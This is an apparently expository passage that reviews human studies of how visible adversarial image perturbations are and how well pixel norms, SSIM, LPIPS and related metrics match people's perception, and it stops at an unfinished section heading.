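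These gaps are statistically clear but not very large. When two changes affected about the same number of values, their thresholds in these panda and cat comparisons differed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. Grating thresholds differ by a factor of about 35 between stripes ten pixels wide and one pixel wide. Sen and colleagues did not design their changes to vary in fineness alone, so their experiment probably understates how much visibility can vary at a fixed norm.

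### The least bad measure

A measure that matches human perception poorly in principle could still be a useful approximation. A perfect measure would give the same distance for every just-noticeable version of a photograph. After dividing each distance by the photograph's distance from a blank image, Sen and colleagues found that the distances varied least under the L3 norm. This is consistent with the panda comparison above, where the attack and the scattered pixels would be at the same distance if p were about 3.3.

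They also tried three measures that are not pixel norms. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one picture's histogram of pixel values into the other's, so it ignores where the pixels are. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern within small windows. The third is the distance between the lists of 2,048 numbers that Inception V3 computes for each picture in its last hidden layer. None gave constant distances, and all three fitted worse than L3.

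Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, use a ratio to express the mismatch between pixel distance and perception. For each photograph, they take the median distance at which people noticed each kind of change, then divide the largest of these distances by the smallest, so a measure that matched perception perfectly would give a ratio of 1.

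| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

By this standard L∞ does better than L3 on the panda, and L3 does only slightly better on the other two photographs. However, the table leaves out "give up" answers, which made up about half the answers for single-value changes. This makes a lone red value look easier to notice than it is. The panda's L2 and L3 ratios both match a comparison between a lone red value and the whole picture, so the omission makes L3 look worse. It makes L∞ look better, because the true threshold for a lone value would widen the range of L∞ distances.

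Sen and colleagues also ran a version that keeps the "give up" answers as infinitely large values and uses the first quartile instead of the median. L3 then scores 5.7 on the macaw and 7.6 on the cat, against 21.6 and 24.2 for L∞. L∞ is still slightly better on the panda, at 17.1 against 20.3 for L3. Overall, L3 is therefore the best of these measures, but it is still poor.

On the macaw image, people noticed scattered red pixels at a median feature distance of 1.8 and the PGD attack at 13.6. But Sen and colleagues had computed both attacks against Inception V3, the same network that supplied the features. An attack on a network is designed to disturb its internal activity while changing the picture very little, so a large feature distance is expected. The result counts against using the attacked classifier's own features to measure visibility, but it is weaker evidence about features from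 a different network.

### Errors in both directions at a budget of 8

The 2020 paper applies the results to an L∞ budget of 8 steps and finds that the budget excludes some attacks people don't notice and includes some they do. When the change affects only the small block on the cat, Inception V3 switches from "cat" to "lynx" at 20 steps, but the typical participant notices nothing until 35. Changes of 20 to 34 steps therefore fool the classifier without being noticed, but a robustness test at 8/255 would not include them. On the panda, people notice the FGSM attack at 4 steps, so the upper half of the budget contains visible attacks.

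Raising the budget to 34 would cover the attack on the cat, but it would also allow versions of the panda attack more than eight times as strong as the weakest one people notice.

Three photographs are enough to reject the central hypothesis, because one clear counterexample refutes a claim about every photograph. They are too few to show that L3 would remain the best approximation for other photographs. The thresholds are also rough, because participants used their own desktops, laptops and tablets at unknown viewing distances. However, each participant judged all ten kinds of change, so differences between screens can't easily explain why the typical person needed 62 steps for one change and 37 for another.

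The task probably made the changes easier to notice than they would be in practice. Participants watched the picture change in place and could return to the original whenever they liked, whereas a human inspector often has no original, as Sen and colleagues acknowledge. Each participant also decided what counted as "just noticeably different", which a forced-choice task would have avoided. A cautious participant would have higher thresholds for most kinds of change, so differences in caution affect the absolute figures more than the comparisons between kinds of change. The figure of 4 steps for FGSM attacks therefore doesn't establish the limit of human vision.

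### Detection rates at 4, 8 and 16 steps

Other researchers fix the budget and measure how often people detect the change. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a way to alter photographs of faces so that image generators can't learn to imitate the person. In the study, 26 volunteers compared pairs of photographs side by side, 30 pairs at each budget, and said either which one was perturbed or that both were the same. The volunteers were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

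The paper treats 35% as chance performance because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained an altered photograph, so "the same" was always wrong. Someone who saw no difference would score 0% by always answering "the same", and about 50% by always guessing one of the two photographs. A score of 35% is therefore ambiguous. If the volunteers picked the wrong photograph in another 35% of pairs, they were guessing. If they answered "the same" in all the remaining pairs, they were right every time they chose a photograph. The results at the larger budgets are easier to interpret because guessing can't be expected to beat 50%. The volunteers could see at least some of the changes at 8/255 and most of them at 16/255.

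People can also detect changes at these budgets without an original beside them. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge single photographs of birds as perturbed or not. Each person saw ten birds in five versions, one clean and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the weakest attacks, but they flagged a majority of the pictures at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Since they rarely flagged pictures at 1/255, they can't have had a strong habit of answering "perturbed", so the high rate at 8/255 reflects real detection. Even if they had wrongly flagged 20% of the clean pictures, d′ would be about 1.7.

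*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports much lower rates for its own attack, M-Attack-V2 (27.4% at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255). It also reports accuracy on clean images, which was 93.1% in the 8/255 test and 98% in the 16/255 test. The false-alarm rates were therefore 6.9% and 2%, which lets us calculate sensitivity here.

- At 8/255, d′ = z(0.274) − z(0.069) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88.
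- At 16/255, d′ = z(0.42) − z(0.02) = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85.

With these sensitivities, people shown an attacked image and a clean one and asked which was attacked would be right about 73% of the time at 8/255 and 90% at 16/255. The paper emphasises that 58% of the attacked images at 16/255 passed the human check, but these participants were very reluctant to call an image perturbed. Inspectors with the same eyesight who were willing to flag 20% of clean images would catch about 84% of those attacked images. These calculations are approximate because they use averages over ten groups and because a false-alarm rate near zero makes d′ sensitive to a few answers. If the false-alarm rate at 16/255 had been 4%, d′ would be 1.55.

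At 8/255, then, people flagged over 80% of the attacked bird pictures but only about 27% of the images attacked with M-Attack-V2. The tasks differed in several ways. Redgrave and Czajka first showed their participants examples of clean and attacked pictures, then showed each bird five times, once without any perturbation. The attacks also differed. With a budget of 8 steps, M-Attack-V2 moved each value by only about 6 on average. None of the three studies reports the viewing distance or the brightness of the screens, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the perturbations.

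Fazlija and colleagues avoid some of these problems in their protocol for attacks without a pixel budget. They test participants for colour blindness, check that they understand the task, and mix real images with attacked ones. They also set their tolerance for the difference in average ratings in advance, at 0.2 points, so researchers can't claim imperceptibility just because their study was too small to find a difference.

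### Different attacks at the same budget

A second study in the M-Attack-V2 paper, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, compares four attacks at 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed, but all of them were. The table sets the results beside the average perturbation sizes from the paper's main tests.

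| Attack | Average change per value (L1), in steps | Root-mean-square change (L2), in steps | Selected as perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 13.8 | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.7 | 11.2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 7.7 | 9.2 | 30% |

These percentages are not detection rates, because each participant had to select half of the images. The four figures therefore average 50% however visible the attacks are, and even if all four attacks had been obvious, the least obvious would still have had a low score. There were also no clean images, so false alarms couldn't be counted. For both reasons, the 30% for M-Attack doesn't mean that 70% of its images would go unnoticed.

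The study does show how the attacks rank, and pixel norms don't fully predict that ranking. All four attacks had the same L∞ budget, but participants selected AnyAttack's images nearly three times as often as M-Attack's. The L1 and L2 sizes explain part of the ranking, since the two attacks with smaller average changes were selected less often. They don't explain why participants selected AnyAttack's images far more often than those of SSA-CWA, which made slightly larger changes by both measures.

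Automatic scores also vary at a fixed budget. Many papers now report LPIPS, which compares two images by a neural network's internal activations. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks on street scenes, both limited to 8/255. The attack that altered 99.3% of the pixels had 7.7 times the LPIPS of the one that altered 61.3%. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, LPIPS at 8/255 averages 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across images. LPIPS is no substitute for asking people, and *RAID* explicitly declines to call its perturbations imperceptible based on their LPIPS scores. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also makes "no claim of invisibility" for its attacks at 8/255, because close inspection reveals some of them.

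### Six experts and a printed ballot

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who takes over a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a machine counts the bubble as filled. The study needed a limit on how visible the noise could be, because the voter must not suspect anything. The voter has no clean copy of that bubble but can compare it with the other candidates' empty bubbles.

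Kamal and colleagues describe 8/255 as an established standard for imperceptible attacks on CIFAR-10 and want an equivalent for ballots. They attacked four classifiers at six L∞ budgets, from 4/255 to 255/255, and printed the resulting ballot bubbles. Six US election security experts looked at the prints and each chose a level they considered undetectable for each classifier. The paper adopts 16/255, the most common choice.

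The experts agreed much less than that figure suggests. Of their 24 choices, 10 were for 16/255, 9 were for a smaller budget and 5 were for a larger one. The choices also depended heavily on the target classifier. For attacks on CaiT, a transformer network, three experts chose 4/255 and the other three chose 8/255. For attacks on ResNet-20, a convolutional network, all six chose 16/255 or 32/255. The paper therefore treats attacks on CaiT at 16/255 as imperceptible, although every expert had set a lower limit for them.

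The experts also set limits for L1 and L2 attacks. Their L1 limits again varied between classifiers, with a typical choice of 4 for CaiT and 20 for ResNet-20. Their L2 limits varied much less, with medians between 2 and 3 for all four classifiers, whereas the L∞ medians ranged from 6 to 24 steps. On these small, mostly blank pictures, L2 therefore matched the experts' judgement better than L∞ did.

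This is weak evidence for L2 in general, because only six judges took part and they had only a few widely spaced levels to choose from. They chose by inspection and didn't have to pick out attacked bubbles from clean ones, so we can't infer how often a voter would notice an attacked bubble. The budgets describe the file sent to the printer, and the contrast on paper depends on how the printer reproduces faint greys. We can therefore infer little from a limit of 16/255 for printed ballots about how visible the same budget would be on a screen.

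## Can a small pixel distance change what an image shows?

A robustness score depends more on whether any images within the allowed pixel distance would be put in another category by people than on whether people can see the change. Researchers have to search for such images deliberately and then ask people what they see.

### Three experiments on digits and thumbnails

Sharif and colleagues did this for three norms, with 399 participants in total. Each participant saw only one kind of image and picked the best label from a list of ten. The study used labels rather than similarity ratings because images can be alike in many ways. If groups who saw different versions of an image disagree about what it shows, the versions can't be perceptually similar.

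One group saw unaltered images. Another saw ordinary adversarial examples, which an algorithm had generated to fool a neural network but not people. A third group saw images that Sharif and colleagues had designed to mislead people too, at about the same distance from the originals as the ordinary adversarial examples. Each person labelled 25 images, each shown at its original size and at two and four times that size. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

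| Norm and dataset | Distance from the original | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible while fooling both people and the network. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784. The ordinary attack changed slightly more, 4.90%, without making the digits harder to read. Guessing would give a score of 10%, so people's score of 3% means that they saw a different digit. They were nearly as confident (4.19 out of 5) as the people who saw the originals (4.47).

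An algorithm made both kinds of altered thumbnail, steering the ordinary attacks towards high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original and the misleading ones towards low similarity. At the same L2 distance of 6, people correctly classified 89% of the ordinary attacks but only 57% of the misleading ones. Their confidence fell to about 3 out of 5 for the misleading thumbnails under both norms. Participants had to choose a category even if they recognised nothing, so we can't tell how many thumbnails looked like a different object and how many had become unreadable.

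The budgets for the thumbnails were large. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is 25.5 steps, more than three times the usual 8. An L2 distance of 6 is about three and a half times the largest L2 distance that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows on a thumbnail. Sharif and colleagues defend these budgets by saying that earlier work commonly used such combinations of norm, threshold and dataset, although they chose the L2 figure themselves because they found no published limit. They grant that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, but warn that lower thresholds might also prevent algorithms from finding adversarial examples. This is not much of a concern at 8/255, where attacks fool even the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on more than half of the test images. The experiments therefore leave open whether a budget of 8/255 preserves the category.

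Another objection is that no attack algorithm produced the misleading digits. Sharif and colleagues answer that the norms and thresholds "in principle permit" images that mislead people. They do not claim that published attacks do so. Permitting such images is enough to raise a problem for a robustness claim, because the claim covers every image in the ball, however it was made.

### Why a constant answer must be wrong somewhere

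Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. The alteration changes which category people put the image in, but the model's classification stays the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and robust models still classify it as a 3.

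Some such error is unavoidable if the ball is too large. Write O(x) for the label that people give to image x, with O(x) = ⊥ if they can't label it at all. Take an image x that people label y, and let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that moves it into another category:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

Suppose a classifier f gives the same answer for every image in the ball of radius ε around x, and ε is at least ε*(x). The ball then contains x, which people label y, and some image x₂, which people label y′. Since f(x) = f(x₂) but the labels differ, f must be wrong about at least one of the two images. This is true however the classifier works, so better training can't prevent it.

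A radius below ε*(x) avoids the problem for the image x. But ε*(x) varies between images, so a single budget for a whole dataset must be below the smallest ε*(x), which leaves larger harmless changes untested.

An ideal distance would treat all harmless changes as small and all other changes as large. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with people if, for every image x, all images in the same category as x are closer to it than any image in another category. They show that finding an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, one could classify any new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each category and choosing the label of the nearest. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for two with different labels.

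This result still leaves room for useful threat models, because alignment is a very strong requirement. Every image of a cat must be closer to every other image of a cat than to any image of a dog. A threat model can be useful without this if, for example, the set it allows around each original contains many harmless changes and none that change the category.

### A certificate that people contradict

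Tramèr and colleagues tested models on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. They searched for invariance examples automatically by comparing each test digit with training digits of other classes, which they first shifted, rotated and resized slightly to get a close match. Under L∞, they blended the test digit towards its match as far as the perturbation limit allowed. Under L0, they copied only the clusters of pixels needed to form the new digit, an average of 26 pixels in the successful cases. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand.

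Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. The automated attack succeeded on 55% of digits under L0, 21% under L∞ at a budget of 0.3, and 37% at 0.4. The handmade L∞ examples succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

The next table shows the robust accuracy of four models and their agreement with people. Agreement is the share of successful invariance examples to which the model gives the new label that people chose. ABS is a defence that classifies a digit by how well a learned model of each class can reconstruct it, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

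| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The two models with the best robust accuracy at 0.3 matched the human label on none of the invariance examples at that budget. These percentages come from small sets of images, since few attacks at 0.3 succeeded, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader test. They trained models with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and those with larger budgets matched human labels less often. Even a model trained with a budget of 0.1 did worse on invariance examples than an undefended one.

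They also tested a model by Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a certificate proving that, for at least 87% of the test digits, the model gives the original, correct label to every image within an L∞ distance of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at this distance, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the original label was often no longer right, since people had changed their answer on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones. A program that always repeated the original label would therefore agree with people about as often as the model did.

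A model can be this stable on MNIST and still get nearly all ordinary digits right because the pixels are mostly close to black (0) or white (1). A change of at most 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so checking which pixels are above 0.5 recovers the original digit almost exactly. People don't read digits by applying this threshold, so if part of the outline drops to 0.6 and the background beside it rises to 0.4, that part looks faint to them, and the strokes that are still bright may form another digit.

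Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a simple mathematical model. Suppose one feature of an image is either −½ or +½, and its sign determines the human label. A second feature is either −1 or +1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in a curated dataset its sign nearly always matches the label. A classifier that uses only the second feature will do very well on the test set, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But changing the first feature by slightly more than ½ can change the human label without changing the classifier's answer. Neither ordinary nor robust accuracy can be used to detect this fault, because the test set contains almost no images in which the two features disagree.

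Training on rotated and shifted digits should discourage a model from using such accidental features. It did make models agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method had yet improved resistance to invariance attacks while preserving resistance to ordinary ones.

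A budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is very large for photographs, so the MNIST results don't transfer directly. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same conflict exists for photographs and will become apparent once models withstand larger perturbations. In their example, an L2 change of 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size leaves the goldfinch easily recognisable. Any photograph of a small object allows a similar replacement, because the object occupies few pixels.

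### What people see at 8/255

For CIFAR-10, researchers usually assume that a perturbation must exceed 8/255 to change an image's category. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They divide each ball into images that keep their human label and images that lose it, and assume that a ball of radius 8/255 contains only images that keep it. They show a frog that has begun to look like a deer at 16/255, and say that many attacks at 32/255 change the label outright.

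Their evidence is a set of example pictures, with no experiment on people. They also report that one standard form of adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9% when the training budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255. They attribute the drop to teaching the model to answer "frog" for something that looks partly like a deer. This is plausible, but training a model to withstand a stronger attack might also lower accuracy when every label is still correct.

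Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether perturbations of up to 8/255 can change what an image shows. They trained what was then the most robust CIFAR-10 model and attacked it on all 10,000 test images with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The model misclassified 2,629 of the attacked images. Three members of the research team then labelled those images, as did GPT-4, a model that handles images and text.

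To estimate how well people would do on the whole benchmark, Bartoldson and colleagues added the average number of images that the three people got right, h, to the model's correct answers:

human accuracy = (7,371 + h) / 10,000

The reported result of 90.46% implies that h was about 1,675, or 64% of the images the model had misclassified. GPT-4 classified 1,160 of those images correctly, so the same formula gives it a score of 85.31%.

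The formula assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, although nobody showed them those images. Each 1% of these images that people mislabeled would lower the estimate by about 0.74 points, so a 5% error rate would reduce it to 86.8%. The invariance attacks also make the assumption a little questionable, since a model can keep its answer on an image that has changed category. The benchmark would then count the model's answer as correct, and the estimate would assume that people gave the same answer.

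The attack searched for images that fool the model, so 90.46% doesn't measure how accurate people would be against an attacker trying to fool them. But some of the raters' mistakes had nothing to do with the attack. The three raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so they also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong. The estimate can't be precise with only three raters, all from the team that ran the study.

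People sometimes guess an image's label correctly or miss something visible, so human accuracy doesn't exactly measure how many images still fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a separate rule, which counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 of the 2,629 images were valid. The other 727 were invalid and make up about 7.3% of the full test set.

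Only about 280 of these 727 images (39%, or 2.8% of the test set) had moved into another category. Bartoldson and colleagues call them deceptive because most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model, for example by calling an attacked horse a dog. The proof above applies to these images, so a model that kept its answer throughout the ball would be wrong somewhere inside it. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object and therefore no right answer. Requiring the original label for them is arbitrary, but it doesn't contradict people in the same way.

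The raters saw only one attacked version of each image, and only images where the model had failed, so a search for perturbations that change what people see could well find more than 280 such cases. A few of the 727 images may also have been unrecognizable before the attack. The study still gives good reason to reject the assumption that perturbations within 8/255 never change the category of a CIFAR-10 image.

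Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. This raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and the human estimate to 96.46%. The correction favours the model because they looked for invalid images only among its errors. Removing errors can only raise the score, while any invalid images among its correct answers still count towards it.

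The lecture demonstration in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* supports the same conclusion but is much weaker evidence. Besides the house that the audience took for a road, it included a picture of the sea that they took for a mountain after an attack within 8/255. The demonstration used only two pictures, and the audience chose from a short list of categories, which makes it easier to agree with the attacker's choice.

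### Large changes that keep the category

It is easier to produce the opposite mismatch, a large pixel distance that leaves what the image shows unchanged. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, which is 3 pixels on a CIFAR-10 thumbnail. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and kept any that the classifier misclassified. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, from 99% to 26% on MNIST, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

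Engstrom and colleagues did not ask people to label the shifted and rotated images, but few people would fail to recognise a horse because it is tilted. Sharif and colleagues measured two of these thumbnails. Shifting and rotating them had changed almost every colour value and put them at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from the originals. In the experiments above, people made many mistakes on images at a distance of only 6.

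In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested people on a large, obvious change. They laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories and asked six people to classify them without a time limit. The people were right more than 93% of the time at every opacity up to 128. If opacity runs from 0 to 255, as is usual, a white part of the pattern at opacity 128 would raise a black pixel by 128 steps, 16 times the budget of 8/255. Most of the five models tested on the same task often became much less accurate at half that opacity. One that had trained on similar patterns held up much better.

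Conversely, a large change can make an image unrecognizable to people without changing the model's answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) describes an algorithm that moves an image at least a chosen L2 distance from the original while keeping the network's answer correct. In a pilot study, five people labelled the resulting CIFAR-10 images, with "cannot tell" as an option. The network classified every image correctly. The table lists the people's accuracy alongside the other L2 results on CIFAR-10, all on the same pixel scale.

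| Change to the thumbnail | L2 distance | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (Borji's pilot) | 0 | 85% |
| Borji's attack | 2.5 | 88% |
| Borji's attack | 5 | 63% |
| Random noise (Borji's pilot) | 5 | 50% |
| Ordinary attack (Sharif and colleagues) | 6 | 89% |
| Attack designed to mislead people (Sharif and colleagues) | 6 | 57% |
| Borji's attack | 8 | 37% |
| Borji's attack | 16 | 8% |
| Small rotation and shift (Engstrom and colleagues) | at least 15.83 | not measured |

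At a distance of about 16, one thumbnail shows a tilted but recognisable animal, while another shows coloured noise. An L2 ball large enough to include the tilted animal would therefore also include images in which people see nothing they can name. The comparison between studies is rough, because participants saw the images under different conditions and only Borji's could decline to answer. Borji's results are also imprecise, with only 12 answers for the attack at a distance of 16, but the fall from 85% to 8% is far too large to be sampling error.

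At that distance, people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, so most of these images had become unrecognizable rather than changing category. A network that still answers "dog" with full confidence is responding to something people can't see. Adversarial training did not help. A model that classified 45% of images correctly under ordinary attacks kept its original answer on every image at the largest distance Borji tried.

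## How well do learned perceptual metrics predict human judgements?

Pixel norms compare two images using only the differences between colour values at the same position. A perceptual metric compares larger parts of the images and scores how different they should look to a person. If these scores matched human judgements closely enough, a threat model could limit the score instead of the pixel changes. The best-known learned metric predicts people's average judgements of photographs quite well but is much less reliable for faint patterns on plain backgrounds.

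### SSIM compares small windows

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, involves no learning. It compares the two images through a small window that moves across both. In each window, let m and m′ be the mean brightness of the two images, v and v′ the variances of their pixel values, and c the covariance, which is high when both images are light and dark in the same places. The score for the window is

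SSIM = (2mm′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((m² + m′² + C₁)(v + v′ + C₂)).

The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the score stable when the window is dark or flat. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

Suppose an attacker adds stripes to a flat grey field, alternately 8 levels lighter and 8 levels darker. If each stripe is one pixel wide, then v and c are 0 and v′ is 64. With the usual value of 58.5 for C₂, the score is 58.5/122.5, or about 0.48. If each stripe is ten pixels wide, the standard window is too small to contain much of the pattern and the brightness changes only gradually inside it, so v′ stays low and the score is about 0.9. SSIM therefore scores the fine stripes as the much larger change, but on an ordinary desktop screen people easily see the broad stripes and may miss the fine ones.

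### LPIPS step by step

LPIPS compares images by the internal activations of a neural network trained to classify photographs. Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018, after finding that such activations predict people's similarity judgements well. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simple version of it.

1. Run both images through the network and record the output of several layers. In AlexNet, these are the first five layers that set negative values to zero. Each layer's output is a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers, one for each channel. A channel responds to a particular feature, such as an edge at a certain angle.
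2. Divide the list at each position by its own length, so that every list has an L2 norm of 1.
3. Divide all the values from a layer by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid.
4. Join the results from all the layers into one long list, φ(x), and measure the L2 distance between the lists for the two images:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The second step removes the overall strength of the response. For example, if a position has two channels with activations (3, 4) for the original image, dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the altered image doubles both activations to (6, 8), the normalised values are the same and this position adds nothing to the distance. If the altered image gives (4, 3), which normalises to (0.8, 0.6), the position adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the squared distance before the scaling for layer size.

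The scaling in the third step makes each layer contribute an average over its positions, which keeps large layers from dominating the total. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, AlexNet's first layer has 55 by 55 positions and its fifth has 13 by 13. Without the scaling, the first layer would contribute about 18 times as many lists as the fifth.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a weight for each channel to human choices. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out these weights because Zhang and colleagues had found that LPIPS was a good substitute for human judgement even without them. Laidlaw and colleagues also take a final square root that the original formula omits, so a distance of 0.5 in their version would be 0.25 in the original, even before any difference in the weights. Distances from AlexNet also tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50, another standard classifier. Readers therefore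 need to know which version and network produced an LPIPS score to interpret it.

### Choosing the closer image and detecting a change

The human data used to fit the weights come from participants who saw a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, compression and the output of image-processing networks, but not adversarial perturbations.

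DreamSim, which Fu, Tamir and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same kind of question to whole scenes. Its dataset contains about 20,000 sets of three synthetic images, a reference and two variations from the same category, and includes only sets on which the participants agreed. The variations differ in attributes such as pose, layout and colour. DreamSim combines features from several large pretrained networks, which its designers adjusted to reproduce the participants' choices.

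Choices like these rank images by similarity, but they don't show when a difference becomes visible. Both versions may be obviously different from the original, and in DreamSim's data they nearly always are. Squaring all of a metric's scores or multiplying them by ten would also leave its agreement with the choices unchanged, so even perfect agreement would not identify the score that corresponds to a just-noticeable difference. DreamSim's choices also can't test label preservation, because all three images in a set show the same category.

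Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran a detection test, in which people briefly saw two images and said whether they were the same. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same procedure for adversarial examples.

### Fourteen thousand same-or-different judgements

Participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw a photograph and an attacked version of it in random order. Each image appeared for one second, separated by a quarter-second blank screen to prevent a flicker that would reveal the change. Participants answered "same" or "different". Some pairs were identical, and participants called only 4.1% of these different.

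The study covered seven attacks, each at three bounds, with about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs. The photographs came from a 100-category subset of ImageNet. For each attack, Laidlaw and colleagues computed the perturbations against a classifier they had trained to resist that attack. The table gives the share of attacked pairs that people called different.

| Attack | What it changes | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
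|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 steps) | every colour value, by a limited amount | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (600, 1,200 and 2,400 steps) | colour values, by a limited total | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | the frequencies that JPEG files store | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | the positions of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | the colours, across the whole picture | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (0.25, 0.5 and 1) | anything within an LPIPS bound | 7% | 9% | 25% |
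| LPA (0.25, 0.5 and 1) | anything within an LPIPS bound | 14% | 27% | 45% |

At the standard budget of 8/255, people noticed the L∞ attack in 39% of pairs. The false-alarm rate was only 4.1%, so this indicates real sensitivity, with d′ = z(0.39) − z(0.041), or about 1.46. Someone with that sensitivity who was shown an altered pair and an identical pair would correctly pick the altered one about 85% of the time. At 4 steps, d′ is about 0.5 and they would be right 64% of the time.

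In Redgrave and Czajka's experiment, people flagged more than 80% of bird photographs attacked at 8/255, even without an original beside them. One-second displays probably explain part of the difference, since they leave little time to look for speckle. The attacks also differed, so neither figure is a general detection rate for 8/255.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe bounds in the same column as having similar visibility, but this is only roughly true. Detection ranges from 9% to 42% at the medium bounds and from 25% to 75% at the large ones.

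The last two rows are a direct test of LPIPS as a budget, because both attacks, PPGD and LPA, search for a misclassified image within the same AlexNet LPIPS distance of the original. At a bound of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the PPGD changes and 27% of the LPA changes, so two attacks with the same budget can differ threefold in how often people notice them. PPGD needed a bound of 1 to become about as visible as LPA was at 0.5. Some of this gap may arise because the bounds are upper limits and PPGD may have stayed further below its bound.

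### What a correlation of 0.94 leaves open

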